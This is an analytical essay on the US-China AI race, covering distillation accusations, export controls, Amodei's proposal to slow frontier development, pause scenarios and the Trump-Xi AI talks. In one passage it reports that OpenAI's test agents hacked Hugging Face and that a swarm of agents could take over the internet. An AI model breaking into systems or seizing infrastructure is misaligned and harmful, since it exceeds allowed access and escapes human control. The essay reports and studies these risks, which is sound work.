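A lab that goes first has to pay for its failed experiments, while its competitors can see from the finished product which goal was worth pursuing. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after someone showed it was possible. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several other labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. But Epoch AI doubts these effects are big enough to offset a large difference in compute.

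Labs also publish much of what they learn, which helps both American and Chinese labs. When DeepSeek explains how it saved computing power, a richer lab can apply the same method to many more chips. Published methods therefore help a lab that is behind keep up, but rarely help it take the lead.

Chinese labs have done well at designing efficient models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each piece of text, according to Quartz (2026). In this design, called a mixture of experts, the model sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts and leaves the rest inactive. It can hold a great deal of knowledge while doing fewer calculations than a conventional model of the same size. This saves Chinese labs compute, but it doesn't remove their disadvantage because American labs can use the same design.

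### Distillation

Developers distil a model by prompting it for answers and training another model on them, as Toner (2026) told a Senate committee. This is cheaper than paying experts to write the answers or having a weaker model find them by trial and error. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

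In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios reports that the labs allegedly used millions of exchanges with advanced models. The American government made the most detailed accusation on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, partly through a grey market of intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

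China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless the next day. It said that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and that American developers had distilled Chinese models too, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance and that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The commerce ministry defended distillation more than it denied that Chinese labs had used it. Some of the accused labs have denied that distillation explains their progress.

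Chinese labs very probably distilled American models. The agencies' account of how much this helped is less reliable, and part of it can't be right. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before either American model existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but neither American model could have helped train the original releases, which first made DeepSeek famous.

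They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had not been out for long when K3 appeared in July 2026, so this data could have affected only the later stages of training.

Labs first train a model on trillions of tokens of text and then teach it to reason, write code and use tools. Billions of distilled tokens are a small addition to the first stage but could be a large part of the second, which has become more important. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that the second stage used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that it will use 55% in late 2026. Distillation can therefore save Chinese labs some of the work for which American labs now use the most compute.

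IFP's figures suggest an upper limit on the effect of distillation. IFP predicts an American lead of 13 months from compute alone, twice the actual lead, and attributes the difference of six and a half months to distillation. But efficient designs and training for public tests can also make the lag look shorter. If IFP counted everything that compute can't explain as distillation, the true effect is smaller, perhaps a few months.

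Distillation also has a limit, because a lab can copy only what a released model can already do. A lab that relied mainly on distillation would therefore have trouble leading across the board. But a lab can distil several models, add its own training and surpass each of them at some tasks. K3 beat every American model in Arena's tests of front-end coding. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went too far when he concluded that China "can never get ahead".

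### Have the controls worked?

Supporters of American export controls say the controls have kept China behind and would do more if Washington enforced them properly. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have stayed close through loopholes and distillation, and that closing both could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but Chinese companies also describe their shortage of computing power as serious. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the latest rules would slow the training of its models, and Eddie Wu of Alibaba said his company's shortage could grow more severe over the next two years. Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai has delayed new releases for the same reason.

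The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported 3 million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has thanked the United States for the pressure, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek teams up with Huawei*. Huawei's share of China's AI processor market roughly doubled in two years to a fifth in 2025. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Epoch AI describes how this growth could reinforce itself, as labs that have to use Huawei's Ascend chips find faults in them and help the company fix them.

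A larger market share for Chinese chipmakers doesn't necessarily mean more computing power for China. If imports stopped, Chinese companies would supply the whole market without making any more chips. Epoch AI finds that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, which suggests that US export controls have both slowed the labs and helped Huawei. Beijing's pressure to buy domestic chips has also had both effects, so the controls are not the only cause.

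The gap has widened recently, but this is weak evidence for either side. American labs strengthened their defences against distillation in October, a few weeks before the new rental rule, and released much better models in the same period. The rule came too late to affect models already on sale.

The harm to Chinese labs should also come well before the benefits. If Washington enforces the rental rule, Chinese companies could lose access to about a million H100-equivalents within months. That is more than Huawei's output in 2026, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia this decade.

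## Would China race if the United States slowed down?

If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably keep developing AI, and that alone could end the American lead. It is less certain that Beijing would go further and start a state race. The most careful argument against slowing down requires only that Chinese labs carry on as they are, so it works even if China never races.

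### The argument against slowing

That argument appears in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which mainly recommends a slowdown. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He changed his mind in 2026, after AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's test agents hacked Hugging Face. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

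Amodei proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do whatever its rivals decide. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Without such an agreement, he thinks China limits how far democracies can slow down. His reasoning has four premises:

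1. American companies lead Chinese companies by a limited amount of time.
2. Chinese companies would not slow down just because American companies did.
3. Chinese companies could keep advancing until they passed the Americans.
4. A Chinese lead would endanger the United States and other democracies.

Democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as they lead, so Amodei wants to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", as quoted by Qian. He supports limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

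The congressional commission's 2024 proposal called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI and made no allowance for slowing down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind this kind of view: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, national security depends on who that is, and a rival is racing or likely to race. If all four are true, even a short delay could be disastrous.

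The commission's case therefore depends on China racing or being likely to race, while Amodei's requires only that Chinese companies keep developing AI. Most of the evidence from Chinese plans and spending suggests that China is not racing today.

### How large a lead is enough?

Most broad estimates put China two to nine months behind the United States. Trump claimed in September 2026 that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If Trump were right, Amodei's rule would allow American labs to give up a year of progress. But Trump treated the size of the lead as a reason to protect it and said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

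Qian argues that no lead would feel large enough. In Washington she met people who said a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how big it had to be. Benchmarks had shown China behind for a year, yet people still worried about its engineers, power stations, factories or popular open models. Qian concludes that the obstacle is anxiety more than a lack of measurements, so waiting to "get ahead first" could block a slowdown indefinitely.

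American labs could extend their lead by letting AI do more of their research, but that would defeat the purpose of slowing down, because it is the process Amodei most wants to control. Export controls and defences against distillation don't have this problem.

Qian is probably right about the politics, but her argument doesn't rule out a reasonable threshold. A government could decide, for example, to give up no more than half of the measured lead and to stop if the lead fell below three months. It would have good reason to leave some margin, because the estimates are uncertain and both countries have unreleased models.

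A government with a comfortable lead might still refuse to use it for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead to make AI safe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that this plan assumes the US government would care enough about safety to follow through, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

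### Would Chinese developers keep going?

China's leading developers have their own reasons to keep pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's Tang Jie have plans for reaching it, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has called it the company's primary objective (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). A pause by Anthropic would not make these companies less interested in AGI, and it would give them a rare chance to win customers with the best model in the world.

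The government's likely reaction is harder to predict. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Loke, writing in The Wire China, found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. Transformer describes how American technology companies spread the story through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

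Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the idea of an AI race between the United States and China a potential self-fulfilling prophecy. If Chinese leaders come to believe that Washington is building a technology that will let it dominate China, they may conclude that they have to build it first.

So far, American talk of a race has not led China to set a deadline for AGI in its published plans. Neither AI Plus nor the 15th Five-Year Plan includes one, though both came after the commission's call for a Manhattan Project. Claude Mythos seems to have had more influence, since Beijing reportedly pushed Chinese companies to match it. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that an American slowdown would remove some of the pressure on China to speed up.

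Intentions can change quickly, though, as Beijing's city government showed when it responded to the Politburo's 2023 sentence on general AI. And although China's chips are too scattered to train one model easily, the state could concentrate far more computing power than any Chinese lab has now. The Institute for Progress estimates that a quarter of China's total would roughly equal Colossus 2, the largest American site.

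Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore a good answer to the commission, which assumes from the start that China is racing. It is a weaker answer to Amodei, because it concerns what the Chinese state wants, and Chinese companies might overtake a paused rival even if the state is not racing.

### A six-month pause

The effect of an American pause depends greatly on the size of the lead and on copying, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose American labs stop improving their models for six months, and Chinese labs normally gain one month of progress every month, where a month of progress is what the American frontier gained in a month before the pause.

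If the Chinese labs advance independently, they gain six months on the American labs. A three-month American lead becomes a three-month Chinese lead, and an eight-month American lead shrinks to two months.

Suppose that half of Chinese progress comes from copying American models and half from Chinese labs' own work. If copying stops on the first day, the Chinese labs gain only three months. A three-month American lead disappears, and an eight-month lead falls to five.

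But American models already on sale would stay available during a pause in training, so Chinese labs could keep copying them at full speed until they caught up. If they started a six-month pause three months behind, they would catch up after three months, continue at half speed without better models to copy, and finish a month and a half ahead. If they started eight months behind, they would still have better models to copy when the pause ended, so their dependence on copying would not slow them at all.

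| Chinese progress during the pause | American lead of 3 months at the start | American lead of 8 months at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | China ahead by 3 months | United States ahead by 2 months |
| Half copied, copying stops at once | Level | United States ahead by 5 months |
| Half copied, copying continues until China catches up | China ahead by 1.5 months | United States ahead by 2 months |

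China's reliance on copying would therefore protect the United States much less than it first appears, unless American labs could block distillation before they paused. Amodei also proposes slower progress, which would use up less of the American lead than a complete stop. If American labs worked at half speed for six months while Chinese labs advanced independently at full speed, a three-month lead would disappear and an eight-month lead would fall to five.

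Chinese labs would probably advance more slowly in the lead than they do while catching up, but the calculation assumes the same speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that catching up is easier than pushing ahead because each further advance takes more computing power and data than the last. American labs could also use the pause to prepare for a much larger training run and, if they fell behind, learn from Chinese open-weight models. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of six months of safety research and any decision by Beijing to speed up or slow down in response.

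### If AI speeds up its own progress

A short lead could matter much more once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect progress to accelerate so sharply then that the first country to reach that point stays ahead for good. If they are right, a leader that pauses just before AI can automate research might let its follower get there first.

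Suppose Chinese labs reach that point three months before American labs, and their progress then doubles in speed. By the time American labs reach it, the Chinese labs would have made six months' worth of progress at the old pace. The American labs would still be three months behind, but the gap in ability would have doubled, and it would keep growing if progress kept accelerating.

The best reason to worry about a close follower is that AI might at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts this possibility, but China's shortage of chips would still be a serious handicap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country might need to be far ahead, perhaps by many generations of models, to dominate a nuclear-armed rival. They also point out that competitors can steal models, and that very fast progress makes it more likely that nobody stays in control.

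A slowdown is therefore hard to time. Early on, American labs can give up a few months of their lead with little risk, but they can learn less about the most serious dangers from the models they have then. Extra time for safety is most valuable just before AI takes over AI research, which is also when losing the lead is most dangerous.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, each side takes precautions that look to the other like preparations for an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a simpler problem, the prisoner's dilemma, to show why supporters of racing think both countries must race. In each cell, the first number is how good the result is for the United States and the second is how good it is for China. Only the ranking of the numbers matters, not their size.

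| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Yet both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

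Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers make racing look too attractive. They lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because such a race makes war and loss of control more likely. They also lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. With these changes, if one country holds back, the other gains no more by racing than by holding back too.

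With those numbers alone, though, a cautious government might race, because racing would be no worse than restraint if the other country held back and better if it didn't. The case for restraint becomes much stronger if racing alone is also worse than mutual restraint, for instance because a lone racer could still lose control of its AI. Each country would then want to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

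The security dilemma makes it harder for the United States and China to trust each other. Amodei wants a larger American lead so that the United States can be careful. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Beijing might well pay more attention to the chip controls than to the caution they are supposed to allow. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

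Even an offer to talk can arouse suspicion. Asia Times reported that when news of planned AI talks appeared in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They also expected further American restrictions, which they thought would push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency.

Americans can misread China in the same way. Beijing may have restricted AI researchers' travel mainly to stop foreign companies from hiring them, but officials in Washington could see the policy as preparation for a secret project.

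### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to talk about AI's risks but set no limits on how fast either country develops it.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had reported that these would be the first such talks under the Trump administration. At the summit a few days later, the two leaders established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*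 (2026).

The incident channel could help if, for example, an AI agent from one country broke into computer systems in the other. Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

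Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also share testing methods at the next session of the dialogue, in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By early December, no public report had confirmed that the session took place.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. They promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety while China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new chip rules.

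Bessent described the most specific result the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

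It is also unclear what Trump wants from China on regulation. He said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But that same week in Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, and regular meetings might build some trust. But these contacts are little evidence of whether China would join a slowdown, because Trump has ruled out an American one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may be about the most that relations currently allow, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A formal agreement to slow down would also require inspections, and Rendall and colleagues question whether governments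 would accept enough monitoring to make it work.

### Signs that Beijing had started to race

If American labs slowed down, the US government would need to know whether China was using the time to race. Several signs would be visible from outside China, although most could have other explanations.

| Sign | What outsiders might see | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled chips | Officials take chips from competing companies for one or two training sites, and customers of those companies lose service | Demand for AI services has outgrown supply |
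| Merged labs | Leading researchers from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba move to one state-backed team | Start-ups run short of money and sell themselves |
| Closed models | Regulators refuse licences for open-weight releases, or several labs stop publishing together | Companies want to earn more from their best models |
| Secrecy | Well-known researchers stop publishing and disappear from conferences | Companies or officials fear that foreigners will hire them or copy their work |
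| New priorities | Leaders set a date for AGI and move chips or money from AI Plus to model training | Officials adopt a fashionable slogan without changing much else |

Merging labs and pooling their chips would be the strongest evidence that China was racing, since both would hurt successful companies and would be hard to explain as ordinary business. A closed model would be weak evidence on its own, because Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed. Several of these changes within a few months would be much more worrying than any one of them.

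Some of the older evidence against a race has weakened. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to low government investment in frontier AI, the free movement of researchers and the large number of open-weight models. Since then, the Chinese state has invested in DeepSeek and restricted some researchers' travel, though the best Chinese labs still publish most of their strong models.

Some of these signs would appear too late to help. A new site on the scale of Colossus 2 would take a year or more to build, and satellites would probably reveal it. Officials could reassign chips in existing data centres much faster, perhaps without anyone abroad noticing for months. American labs could lose a three-month lead in that time, while an eight-month lead would give Washington a better chance to notice and respond.
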